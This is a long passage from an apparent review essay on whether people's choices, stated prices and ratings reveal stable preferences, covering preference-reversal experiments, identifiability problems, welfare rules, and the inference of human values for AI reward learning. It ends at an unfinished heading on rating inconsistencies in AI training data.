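Attempts to reproduce the effect have found it to be weaker or absent. In 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment in which people stated how much they would need to be paid to listen to unpleasant sounds. The effect was much smaller than in the original and could have been due to chance. So we can't assume that any arbitrary number can set the price of a bet. But the original results still expose a weakness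 in the argument from consistency, because sensible differences between someone's prices show only that they have stable views about which things are better, and the overall level of the prices could come from something else.

Preferences can also become stable through the act of choosing. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) tested 84 students with unpleasant sounds, chosen because the students were unlikely to have existing preferences about them. The sounds differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which counted towards payment. One group read descriptions of sounds, and a second also heard them. A third chose between each sound and an otherwise identical one that earned fewer points, and a fourth made choices that involved trade-offs. Everyone then compared ten new sounds in all 45 possible pairs.

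Preferences stabilised fastest in the group that had faced real trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and repeating choices both increased stability, measured by people's decisions and their own reports. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that people construct preferences in an unfamiliar area and act more like the consumers of economic theory once they have experience. Plott would expect the same progress from erratic to stable answers. A student who settles on taking the most points and putting up with the noise might have discovered that they don't mind loud sounds, or might have adopted a rule and kept to it.

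### Different starting points, same market

A more telling experiment would start people at different prices and see whether those prices converge. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, ran one with 204 students, using auctions in which the median ask set the price. Each student owned a bet that paid £50 with a probability of 0.05 and £1 otherwise. Before the first round, they predicted the price in another group by picking a range from one of two lists. The middle range was £10 to £14.90 on one list and £3.10 to £4 on the other.

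The lists contained no information about the bet, but first-round market prices averaged £10.19 in groups with the high list and £6.90 in groups with the low one. After eight rounds, the averages were £6.33 and £4.38, so practice had closed about two-fifths of the gap. Curves fitted to the prices seemed to approach different values (£6.35 and £4.75), although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

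Isoni and colleagues also exposed people to market prices without giving them costly mistakes to learn from. Some participants owned a bet that paid £9 with probability 0.2 and £2 otherwise, but traded alongside owners of better bets, so the market price was always between £7 and £9. Most sold at this high price in every round and so had nothing to correct, yet their average ask rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In control groups where everyone owned the poorer bet, the average ask fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

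The researchers then moved these participants into new groups where everyone owned the poorer bet. Their average ask dropped to £5.35 before they saw any new prices, which suggests they had some sense that their asks had drifted too high. But after eight more rounds, the market price was still £4.42, compared with £3.68 in the control groups.

Isoni and colleagues argue that full convergence would have supported preference discovery, and that no convergence would have supported the view that people have no preference until they are asked. The partial convergence they found fits imprecise values better than either view. Someone whose imprecision interval for a bet runs from £5 to £17 will recognise a mistake if they ask £20 and miss a sale at £18. If they ask £15 and miss a sale at £8, they can't tell whether they have lost anything, so they have no clear reason to change their price. Experience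 would then rule out extreme prices, but earlier cues could still influence where people settle within the interval.

These results also conflict with Braga and colleagues' finding that people rarely follow market prices. One possible reason is that Isoni and colleagues did not let participants play any bets until the end, so they had little besides the market price to guide them.

A stronger test would combine high and low starting cues with different kinds of auction, such as the two Braga planned to compare, in which either the second-lowest or the second-highest ask sets the price. If people are discovering stable values, their final prices should not depend on the starting cue or the auction, and each person's final price should match the value derived from choices they made before trading. That match matters because everyone could settle on the same figure, such as a bet's average payoff,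 without learning anything about their own tastes. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the difference between a person's prices for two bets was almost unrelated to the difference between their choice-derived values. If practice strengthened that relationship in every kind of auction, it would be good evidence that people had values to discover.

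## Whether any data can separate the explanations

Even if practice brought people's prices closer to their choices, researchers would need assumptions about bias to conclude that the final prices matched people's true values. Answers alone don't identify true values, because more than one set of values can fit the same answers.

### Counting answers and unknowns

Suppose an experimenter asks about *n* options in *k* response modes, often enough for the noise to average out. That gives *nk* average answers. The most flexible measurement model has a latent value for each option and a separate bias for each option in each mode:

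average answer to option *x* in mode *m* = *v*(*x*) + *b*(*x*, *m*)

This model has *n* values and *nk* biases, so it has *n* more unknowns than answers. A researcher can pick any latent values and find the biases by subtraction. Adding options or modes doesn't help, because every new answer comes with a new bias.

The average choice-derived values and stated prices of the £50 and £12 bets in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment illustrate the problem.

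| Assumption | Value of $-bet | Value of P-bet | Bias in choices ($-bet, P-bet) | Bias in prices ($-bet, P-bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are accurate | £6.55 | £8.18 | None | +£11.77, +£0.69 |
| Prices are accurate | £18.32 | £8.87 | −£11.77, −£0.69 | None |
| The truth is halfway | £12.44 | £8.53 | −£5.89, −£0.35 | +£5.88, +£0.34 |

All three assumptions fit the averages exactly, but the P-bet is better under the first and the $-bet is better under the other two. Splitting the difference favours the $-bet because the two bets differ much more in price than in choice-derived value. Any weighted average that gives prices more than about 15% of the weight ranks the $-bet higher.

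### Restrictions that lead to predictions

The measurement view makes predictions only if something limits the biases. The simplest limit is a constant bias for each mode. For example, people might overprice every bet by £2. With *n* options and *k* modes, this leaves (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) predictions. For two bets and two modes, the only prediction is that the bets differ by the same amount in both modes. But the $-bet was £9.45 higher than the other bet in prices and £1.63 lower in choice-derived values. As shown earlier, letting each mode have any increasing scale wouldn't explain median answers that reverse the order either, so the bias must depend on features of the bets.

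Researchers can also specify the biases in advance. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's earlier answers to hypothetical questions, but they are inconsistent. The method fits a model to the answers in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. It then removes both distortions and identifies the treatment with the highest expected utility.

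This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on what counts as a distortion. The person described earlier, who treats a chance *p* as *p*^1.4, chooses the P-bet, worth £8.78 to them, over the $-bet, worth £7.18. Correcting the probabilities raises these values to £9.60 and £12.50, so the method would pick the $-bet. If their caution about long shots is part of what they want, the correction has replaced their preference instead of recovering it.

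In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti argue for using an explicit model of people's limitations in this way, though they also examine the approach's problems. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that competing models can be hard to distinguish by observing behaviour and yet imply different preferences.

A less demanding restriction is that a bias estimated from some options must carry over to others. The £18.32 price for the $-bet lies 27% of the way from its choice-derived value to its £50 prize. Applying the same percentage to the other four bets in the experiment predicts their prices to within £0.60. This accuracy is impressive for a rule with a single number estimated from one bet, especially as the choice-derived values for three of the bets came from different people.

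However, the rule works almost as well in reverse. If prices are accurate and choices are biased away from the top prize, a rule estimated from the same $-bet predicts the other four choice-derived values to within £0.83. The rule's success therefore suggests that the discrepancy is systematic, but doesn't show whether pricing or choice is biased.

A rule with no latent value can do equally well. Suppose people build a price by adding about 20% of the top prize to about 68% of the bet's average payoff. These percentages come from the prices of the £50 and £12 bets, so only the other three bets test them:

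| Bet | Actual mean price | Predicted from choice-derived value and a pull towards the prize | Predicted from prize and average payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 chance of £40 | £15.74 | £16.10 | £16.01 |
| 0.7 chance of £15 | £9.76 | £10.36 | £10.07 |
| 0.8 chance of £40 | £29.02 | £29.15 | £29.57 |

Average answers can't separate these accounts, because the average latent value of a bet may itself depend on little besides the prize and the odds. Differences between people are more informative. If everyone's prices were pulled equally towards the top prize, the people whose choices implied the highest values for the $-bet would also state the highest prices for it, but these values and prices were only weakly related.

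The pull towards the top prize might be stronger in some people than in others, but each person's pull should be equally strong for both bets. Loomes and Pogrebna found that 57 of the 184 participants priced the P-bet below its choice-derived value, while only ten did so for the $-bet. At least 46 people, a quarter of the sample, must therefore have underpriced the P-bet and overpriced the $-bet relative to their own choices, which a steady pull towards the top prize can't explain. Noise could explain some of these cases, since the price of the P-bet was often close to its choice-derived value.

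Objects of known value, such as the $2 card, provide a different kind of restriction, because they show the size of people's errors directly. But to correct the price of a bet, a researcher must assume that people make the same error with bets as with cards. A bias towards the top prize, for example, would not appear with the card, because the card's top prize and its value are both $2.

An experimenter could get closer to separating the explanations with a card that describes a hundred boxes, 25 containing £50 and the rest empty, and pays its owner the average contents of all the boxes. The card is worth exactly £12.50, but it looks like the $-bet. If people overpriced it as they overprice the $-bet, their mistake would have nothing to do with their attitude to risk. The experimenter would still have to assume that the same mistake affects real bets, but that assumption would be easier to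 defend.

### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

The same problem arises for reward learners, which are systems that use human feedback to infer a numerical score for outcomes. Developers then train an AI to increase that score. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants.

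One model represents a person by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. If the person's behaviour is *π*, any pair of *R* and *p* for which *p*(*R*) = *π* explains it perfectly.

Any behaviour *π* is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could produce *π* whatever reward function it receives. An observer can therefore attribute any values to a person by also attributing the right flaws. Someone who chooses the P-bet but asks more for the $-bet might want money and overprice long shots. The same behaviour fits equally well with wanting to lose money and consistently making mistakes in trying to do so.

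If people pursued their goals perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would remove any ambiguity that mattered. When they pursue their goals imperfectly, ambiguity may remain even if the observer knows everything they would do. Adding response modes doesn't avoid this problem, because stating a price or explaining a choice is also behaviour.

This ambiguity could lead an AI acting on someone's behalf to serve that person badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the reward an AI gets and the most it could have gotten. Whatever the AI does, at least one reward function that it can't rule out would make its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

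A natural response is to prefer simple explanations, since a planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Because any planner and reward function that explain the behaviour can also be used to generate it, no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd explanations are almost that simple:

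- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The rewards are the negatives of these, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

Even a sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If we reverse the signs of all the rewards and have the planner reverse them back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

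These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. In a contrived language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and can change when someone hears an argument. The result about opposite rewards doesn't rely on this claim about complexity.

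The theorem shows that inferring people's values requires some assumption about how they pursue them, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. This does not refute the measurement view. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and so must share some of these assumptions. Hardly anyone would dispute that people prefer £12 to £8. That assumption is enough to exclude the person who wants to lose money, but it doesn't settle whether a 0.8 chance of £12 is better than a 0.25 chance of £50, which is where choices and prices conflict.

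Other work on inferring rewards makes progress by adding assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), in which the added assumption is that a flexible planner starts out nearly rational. The planner then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

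*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. A researcher can always get a perfect fit by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. But this reward generally differs from the true one and can give wrong predictions in a new environment. Experiments that change the environment can therefore help, as can cases in which the reward is known, such as a game where the server gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, because the researcher can then concentrate on what the player believes.

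*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines AI systems that adapt to their users. Observation alone can't separate a user's bias from their preferences, but intervention can if the bias depends on what the user believes. This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it assumes a limit on the form of the bias.

### Recovering some people's preferences

Goldin and Reck show how much researchers can learn about people's preferences from a few assumptions, without a full model of bias. They study frames, which are features of a decision that affect what people choose but not which option is better for them. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% let it when they have to opt out to refuse.

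They assume that customers' preferences don't depend on the frame and that the company assigns frames at random. They also assume that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it, and that making an option the default never pushes anyone away from it.

The 40% who opt in go against the default, so they would also share their data if sharing were the default. Similarly, the 35% who opt out would keep their data private under either policy. These consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and 53% of them (40 out of 75) prefer to share. The other 25% follow whichever default they are given, so the data don't show what they prefer. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share is therefore somewhere between 40% and 65%.

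Without the assumption about the direction of the push, the range widens to 5–100%. A majority could then choose one option under both policies even though most people preferred the other.

The same method can be applied to Loomes and Pogrebna's data by treating choosing and pricing as two frames. Of their 184 participants, 176 usually chose one of the bets and had a higher median price for one of them:

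| | Priced P-bet higher | Priced $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Usually chose P-bet | 24 | 117 |
| Usually chose $-bet | 1 | 34 |

The inconsistencies between choices and prices were almost all in one direction, as the method requires. But only 58 people were consistent, and 24 of them (41%) preferred the P-bet. Among all 176, the share who preferred the P-bet could be anywhere from 14%, if prices are right, to 80%, if choices are right. The method therefore does almost nothing to resolve the original disagreement.

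Inconsistent participants may not have similar preferences to consistent ones. If choices accurately reflect preferences, most people who preferred the P-bet were inconsistent because they priced the $-bet higher, while almost no one who preferred the $-bet priced the P-bet higher. The proportion who prefer the P-bet would then be much lower among consistent participants than among all participants.

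Goldin and Reck suggest two ways to learn more about inconsistent people. Researchers can compare them with consistent people who have similar observable characteristics, or vary something, such as time pressure, that affects how easily the frame sways people but not what they prefer. Using data on pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that a large majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol, but that employees likely to leave the firm within two years were more likely to prefer not to enrol.

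Two assumptions of Goldin and Reck's method matter especially for the debate about construction. The first is that people who choose consistently across frames choose what they prefer. If someone makes the same mistake in both frames, the method counts it as a preference. The second is that a person's preference is the same in both frames, which the strong reading of construction denies. The method can estimate preferences if the second assumption is true, but can't test it. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that some people may think inconsistent choosers have no preference worth recovering, in which case the analysis should stop with the consistent ones.

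### The objection to an inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues question whether people have coherent underlying preferences to recover. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have revealed without them. In their view, this amounts to imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's coherent preferences.

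They give the example of Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not settle which matters more. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination towards the more prominent item, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

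If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, and Infante and colleagues doubt that Joe ever had that ranking, even latently.

They make an exception for cases where the options can be ranked objectively. If energy companies sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has made a mistake. The $2 card is a similar case, but a choice between a P-bet and a $-bet is not, because people can reasonably differ about how much risk to accept.

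The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes infer preferences without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, we can conclude that health matters more to him than sweets do. Hausman also suggested measuring preferences in settings that present the options without bias. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer that Joe may regret eating cake when he looks in the mirror, but would have regretted missing it while he was in the cafeteria. They use preference reversal to challenge the idea of an unbiased setting, since neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased.

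*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends the idea of correcting preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that a corrected preference can be understood in terms of structural rationality, without supposing that an ideal reasoner exists inside the person.

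Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also considers a more plausible interpretation, on which corrected preferences are those a person should have, given their underlying desires and commitments, even if they don't have them yet. But Thoma argues that this doesn't make them discoverable. Someone might prefer a small flat with a short commute after a bad journey, but a large flat near nature after seeing pictures of the countryside. Rationality may require them to settle on one ranking, but neither rationality nor their desires need determine which one. Until they settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them.

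Similarly, someone who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher can become consistent by changing either the choice or a price.

These arguments are strongest against the claim that everyone has a complete ranking that perfect reasoning would reveal. The measurement view does not need that claim. A latent value could be a stable disposition that influences several kinds of answer, like the taste for sweet food in Kivetz and colleagues' example, whether or not an ideal reasoner would endorse it. Whether such a disposition exists is a causal question, so evidence can help answer it, but only if the theory also limits how each response mode distorts the value.

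### Which versions can be tested

Each of the three views has a version that fits any possible set of answers, as well as versions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Version | Testable? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values, with an increasing scale for each mode | Yes | Median prices contradict repeated choices |
| Stable values, with one bias rule for all bets and people | Yes | Fits average prices but not differences between people |
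| Stable values, with any bias for any option in any mode | No | Fits everything |
| Construction by a stated method | Yes | A rule using only the prize and average payoff fits average prices |
| Construction by an unspecified method | No | Fits everything |
| Imprecise values, with a range measured separately | Yes | Many $-bet valuations fall outside the measured range |
| Imprecise values, with whatever range the answers require | No | Fits everything |

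Supporters of the imprecision view could reply that the ranges and valuations in Shi and colleagues' experiment measured different things, but they would then need to say in advance how the two differ.

The strong reading of construction, that no value exists before the question is asked, is hard to test because it claims that something is absent. Finding a value that predicts answers in several modes would count against it, but failing to find one could mean only that researchers had used the wrong rule for how each mode biases answers. The weak reading closely resembles the view that values are stable and features of the question bias the answers. It is easier to test when it specifies which basic values are stable and how features of the question affect the trade-off between them.

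A more demanding test would use a response mode that was not used to fit the theory. Researchers could estimate each person's latent values and biases from choices and prices, then predict how that person will rate new bets. They would need to correct for the bias specific to ratings, using a rule estimated from other people. If the estimated values predicted a person's ratings better than the prizes, the odds and that person's usual rating habits did, there would be good reason to think something stable lay behind the choices, prices and ratings.

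Even a rule that accurately converts choice-derived values into prices would not show which of the two is unbiased. If the conversion loses no information, it can be reversed, and both versions make the same predictions. Treating either the choice-derived values or the prices as the true values therefore requires a reason from outside the data.

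## Whether choice deserves priority over ratings and prices

Many economists treat choices as the standard for judging ratings and prices. Whether they are right depends partly on how the responses will be used. A reliable response mode may not predict what people do elsewhere, and even one that does may not show what is good for them.

### Arguments for choice

One argument for giving choice priority is that most decision theories directly describe choices. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that Kahneman and Tversky explicitly formulated prospect theory only as a theory of choice. When Kahneman and Tversky needed certainty equivalents for a later version, they inferred them from choices instead of asking people for prices.

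Choices also have direct consequences, since someone who picks the P-bet gets to play it. Rating the bet at 50 out of 80 usually earns nothing, and mispricing it under the BDM mechanism may cost only a few pence on average.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer go further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). In a passage that the blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they write that a person's aversion to risk "can only be revealed through choice behavior" and not by a physiological examination. They argue that a theory based on other evidence, such as brain scans, adds to economics only if it predicts new behaviour, which economists can test by observing choices.

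This argument favours choices over unpaid ratings, but not over prices. Someone who states a price under the BDM mechanism makes a decision that affects what they get, so the price is also choice behaviour in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense. A person who picks the P-bet but asks more for the $-bet has therefore made two conflicting decisions, and defining preference as choice gives economists no way to decide between them. Real stakes don't guarantee accurate answers either, since Cason and Plott's students misunderstood a pricing task that paid real money.

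### A rule that never overrules a choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare when choices conflict. They argue that choices can guide such judgements simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect underlying objectives. Their method therefore doesn't require people to have latent values and could be used even if people constructed all their preferences.

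They describe each decision by the set of available options, *X*, and an ancillary condition, *d*, such as the order of the options. Ancillary conditions are much like the frames in Goldin and Reck's method. If *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options that a person is willing to choose, the rule is:

*x* is better than *y* if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any *X* that contains both and any *d*

In other words, the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

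Bernheim and Rangel suggest identifying ancillary conditions by imagining that a planner takes over the decision. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person would have chosen is an ancillary condition, because it describes the act of choosing, which the planner now performs. By this test, the response mode is also an ancillary condition, since a P-bet pays the same whether its owner picked it or priced it.

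Suppose someone's choice-derived values and prices match the averages in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment. Under the rule, these two tasks make the $-bet better than any sum below £6.55, worse than any sum above £18.32, and unranked against the sums in between. For the P-bet, the unranked sums run only from £8.18 to £8.87.

Whether the rule ranks the two bets depends on how stated prices determine what participants receive. Under the BDM mechanism, people price each bet separately against money. Someone who always picks the P-bet in direct choices has therefore never chosen the $-bet when the P-bet was available, so the rule ranks the P-bet higher whatever prices they state. Under the ordinal payoff scheme from the 1990 study, participants may play whichever bet they priced higher. If the same person prices the $-bet higher, they have in effect chosen it over the P-bet, so the rule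 leaves the two bets unranked.

If Loomes and Pogrebna's prices counted as choices in this way, the rule would rank the bets for at most 42 of their 184 participants. Forty participants would have no ranking even without the prices, because they did not pick the same bet in every direct choice. One inconsistent choice is enough to remove the ranking, and a person who prefers the P-bet but mistakenly picks the other bet 5% of the time has about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in eight choices.

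The benefit of this caution is that the rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked the P-bet above the $-bet, the $-bet above £9.50 and £9.50 above the P-bet. Someone offered all three could then take none of them, because each would be available alongside an option ranked above it. People do take something, so the rule can't produce this ranking. Now suppose a person's choices between pairs form this circle, but they take the P-bet when offered all three. The rule still ranks the P-bet above the $-bet and the $-bet above £9.50. It leaves the P-bet and £9.50 unranked, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

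Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options. Researchers who want more rankings must exclude some choices, such as those people made while confused or manipulated. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want an explicit justification. To give direct choices priority over prices, a researcher would therefore need evidence that pricing misleads people in a way that choosing does not.

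### How noise can bias choices

Choices can mislead researchers even when people have stable preferences. In the best-known example of the common ratio effect, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair differs from the first only in that each chance of winning is a quarter as large, so under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second.

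*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that noise could produce this pattern in people whose preferences obey expected utility theory. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noise of the same size would cause more mistakes in the second pair.

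For example, suppose that the riskier bet would need a prize of $4,700 to be exactly as good as the safer option in both pairs. The person judges this matching prize with some error, and the errors are larger in the second pair:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prize that seems to match, on three occasions | $4,500, $4,700, $4,900 | $3,900, $4,700, $5,500 |
| Average | $4,700 | $4,700 |
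| Safer option chosen if the prize is $4,000 | 3 times out of 3 | 2 times out of 3 |
| Safer option chosen if the prize is $5,000 | Never | 1 time out of 3 |

This person takes the safer option less often in the second pair when the prize is $4,000, as in the common ratio effect, but more often when the prize is $5,000. An experimenter could therefore find the effect or its opposite, depending on the prize, although the person's preferences show neither. Asking the person to state the matching prize avoids this problem, because the average answer is $4,700 in both pairs.

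McGranaghan and colleagues used such valuations in an online experiment with 900 people and found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the effect. They also had the same people make choices, and used those choices to show how noise can produce the effect in people who don't have the preference.

Their follow-up study of 2,102 people, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2024), covered 20 combinations of probabilities. The average valuations did show the preference when the researchers cut the chances of winning sharply, but not when they cut them by half or by a fifth. The result therefore depends on the bets as well as the response mode. Previous research had covered a narrow range of bets, and about a third of 143 experiments had used the same probabilities as the $3,000 example.

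### Replies in defence of choices

Stated values are a safe alternative to choices only if their errors average out. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows that the errors may not average out when the noise affects utility, because equal errors in utility do not produce equal errors in money.

For someone whose utility is the square root of the sum won, the true matching prize is about $4,688 in both pairs. Suppose errors raise or lower the safer option's utility by two units in each pair. The person divides by a probability a quarter as large in the second pair, so the same error has four times the effect on the prize. The average stated prize is then about $4,694 in the first pair and $4,788 in the second. In a large enough experiment, researchers could mistake this difference for a preference, although the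 median stays near the true value if small errors are also common.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend looking instead at which option a person chooses more than half the time. In the three-occasion example, the person usually takes the safer option in both pairs when the prize is $4,000 and the riskier one in both when it is $5,000, so this test correctly shows no common ratio effect. The test also works under a wide range of assumptions about noise. They applied it to the 143 earlier experiments, and 41% showed the common ratio effect while 7% showed the opposite. In the 900-person study, the effect and its opposite each appeared in 10% of cases.

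The majority test is less reliable for groups than for individuals. Suppose 60 people prefer the safer option and choose it 95% of the time in the first pair, while 40 people strongly prefer the riskier one and almost always choose it. If noise follows a bell curve and stays the same size, dividing the chances of winning by four lowers the safer option's share from 57% to 46%, so the majority switches even though nobody's preferences violate expected utility theory.

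In another reply, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that noise could explain the earlier findings, but use response times to separate it from preferences. They studied three versions of the common ratio problem and considered only people whose preferences the method could identify in both pairs:

| Version | Preferred the riskier bet to a sure sum | Preferred the riskier bet after the chances were cut |
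|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 61% |
| Second | 12% | 65% |
| Third | 14% | 52% |

These results are good evidence that the effect is real for some bets, if people do choose faster when their preference is stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question whether errors in valuations are symmetrical, because experiments on preference reversals usually find that valuations are biased relative to choices.

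A bias in valuations matters less if it is the same in both tasks. Someone whose two matching prizes should be equal still gives equal answers if they overstate both by $500. But people overprice $-bets much more than P-bets relative to their choices, so comparing the two prices doesn't remove the bias. The advantage that valuations may have in studies of the common ratio effect therefore doesn't carry over to preference reversals.

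Choices also do not always conform best to expected utility theory. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* reports that the most common pattern of choices showed the common ratio effect, which violates the theory, whereas the most common pattern of happiness ratings was consistently risk-averse. If response modes were judged by their agreement with the theory, those ratings would have done better than choices.

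### Reliability

Loomes and Pogrebna found in their second experiment that choosing and pricing were both fairly reliable, so reliability gives no clear reason to trust one over the other. They remain agnostic about which answers are true because it is harder to claim that one kind is true and any other must be biased once researchers accept that answers vary from one occasion to the next.

Self-reports can be more reliable than behaviour. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included self-reports of willingness to take risks, paid tasks such as choices between gambles, and questions about how often people did risky things. The self-reports correlated only weakly with the paid tasks but shared a general factor, a common tendency to take risks, which was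 also related to real activities such as smoking. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, this factor was highly stable, while the paid tasks were generally less so.

This counts against assuming that paid choices are the better measure of a lasting preference. However, a question about general willingness to take risks lets people draw on years of experience, while a rating of a particular bet may be as sensitive to the prize and the odds as a price is.

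The number of questions also matters. If one answer has a reliability of 0.5, the average of eight similar answers with independent errors has a reliability of:

(8 × 0.5) / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89

A general factor that combines many self-reports has an advantage over a single task. A fair comparison would give each response mode the same number of questions or the same amount of time.

Measuring a value through choices takes time, because one choice shows only whether a person values an option at more or less than a given sum. In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, estimating a single value took 36 choices. An ordered list of choices is quicker, but the range of sums on the list can influence the answers. A large survey could instead ask each person about one sum. With nine sums and 909 people, about 101 people would consider each sum, which is enough to estimate the group's typical value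 but not any individual's.

### Predicting behaviour

Researchers can also judge a response mode by how well it predicts what people do elsewhere. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, compared choice with matching, in which people state the amount that would make two options equally good. Someone might choose between $100 now and $150 in a year, for instance, while a matching task would ask what sum in a year would be as good as $100 now. Their two studies covered gains and losses with delays of up to 50 years.

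Hardisty and colleagues found that the choice methods predicted smoking and the payment of credit card debt better than matching did. People also understood the choice methods more easily, but the size and order of the options influenced their answers. Matching gave participants fewer hints about what answers the researchers expected, and it fitted a standard model better. In that model, a sum *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) now, where a higher *k* means greater impatience.

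The best mode therefore depends on the purpose, even within one study. A researcher has a reason to use choices when the aim is to predict smoking, and matching when the aim is to avoid influencing the answers. Choices may predict better partly because they resemble the behavior being predicted. Smokers and borrowers choose between options, and seldom state a sum that would make two options equal.

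Putting real money at stake doesn't guarantee that prices will predict choices well. In two experiments with food, ratings given without any financial incentive predicted people's later choices between two foods better than the prices they offered with real money at stake. This may not hold for larger stakes or for unfamiliar bets, because the stakes were low and a food someone has eaten many times is easier to rate than an unfamiliar bet.

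### Welfare

Even if choices predict behavior accurately, that does not make them the right guide to welfare. A choice task may predict smoking because it captures the impatience that leads people to smoke. For someone who wants to quit, the task would then help predict whether they will smoke tomorrow but be a poor guide to whether smoking would make them better off.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict, in which a person plans to take one option but switches to another when the time comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people may appreciate a reward fully only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this disagreement can't be settled from the pattern of choices alone. Likewise, when someone picks the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher, the two responses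 alone don't show which one to trust.

Evidence about how people answer can justify excluding some responses. Someone who asks $4 for a card worth $2 has probably misunderstood the pricing task, which is a reason to disregard their price for a bet. But their mistake is no reason to disregard the prices of people who price the card correctly. It also doesn't show that the remaining choices are sound, since people might give too much weight to the odds when they choose.

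Thoma (2021) argues that economists' attempts to measure welfare without paternalism won't be even minimally plausible until they rethink the normative foundations of their approach. One possible foundation is respect for people's decisions, which would give direct choice priority when the question is which of two options to provide. If citizens can have only one of two parks, asking them to choose lets them decide, whereas asking what each park is worth leaves an official to infer their decision.

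That argument is less helpful when the decision is about an amount. Suppose a government takes a $-bet away from someone whose values match the averages Loomes and Pogrebna found, and wants to compensate that person. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, more than £18.32 would be enough and less than £6.55 would be too little. A payment of £10 would leave the person better off according to their choices and worse off according to their price.

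## Ratings and comparisons in the data used to train AI models

Reward-learning methods usually treat comparisons and ratings of AI answers as noisy measurements of one underlying score, whether people or other AI models supply them. In this data, the equivalent of a preference reversal is an answer that gets a lower rating than another but beats it in a direct comparison.

### An early test of the two modes

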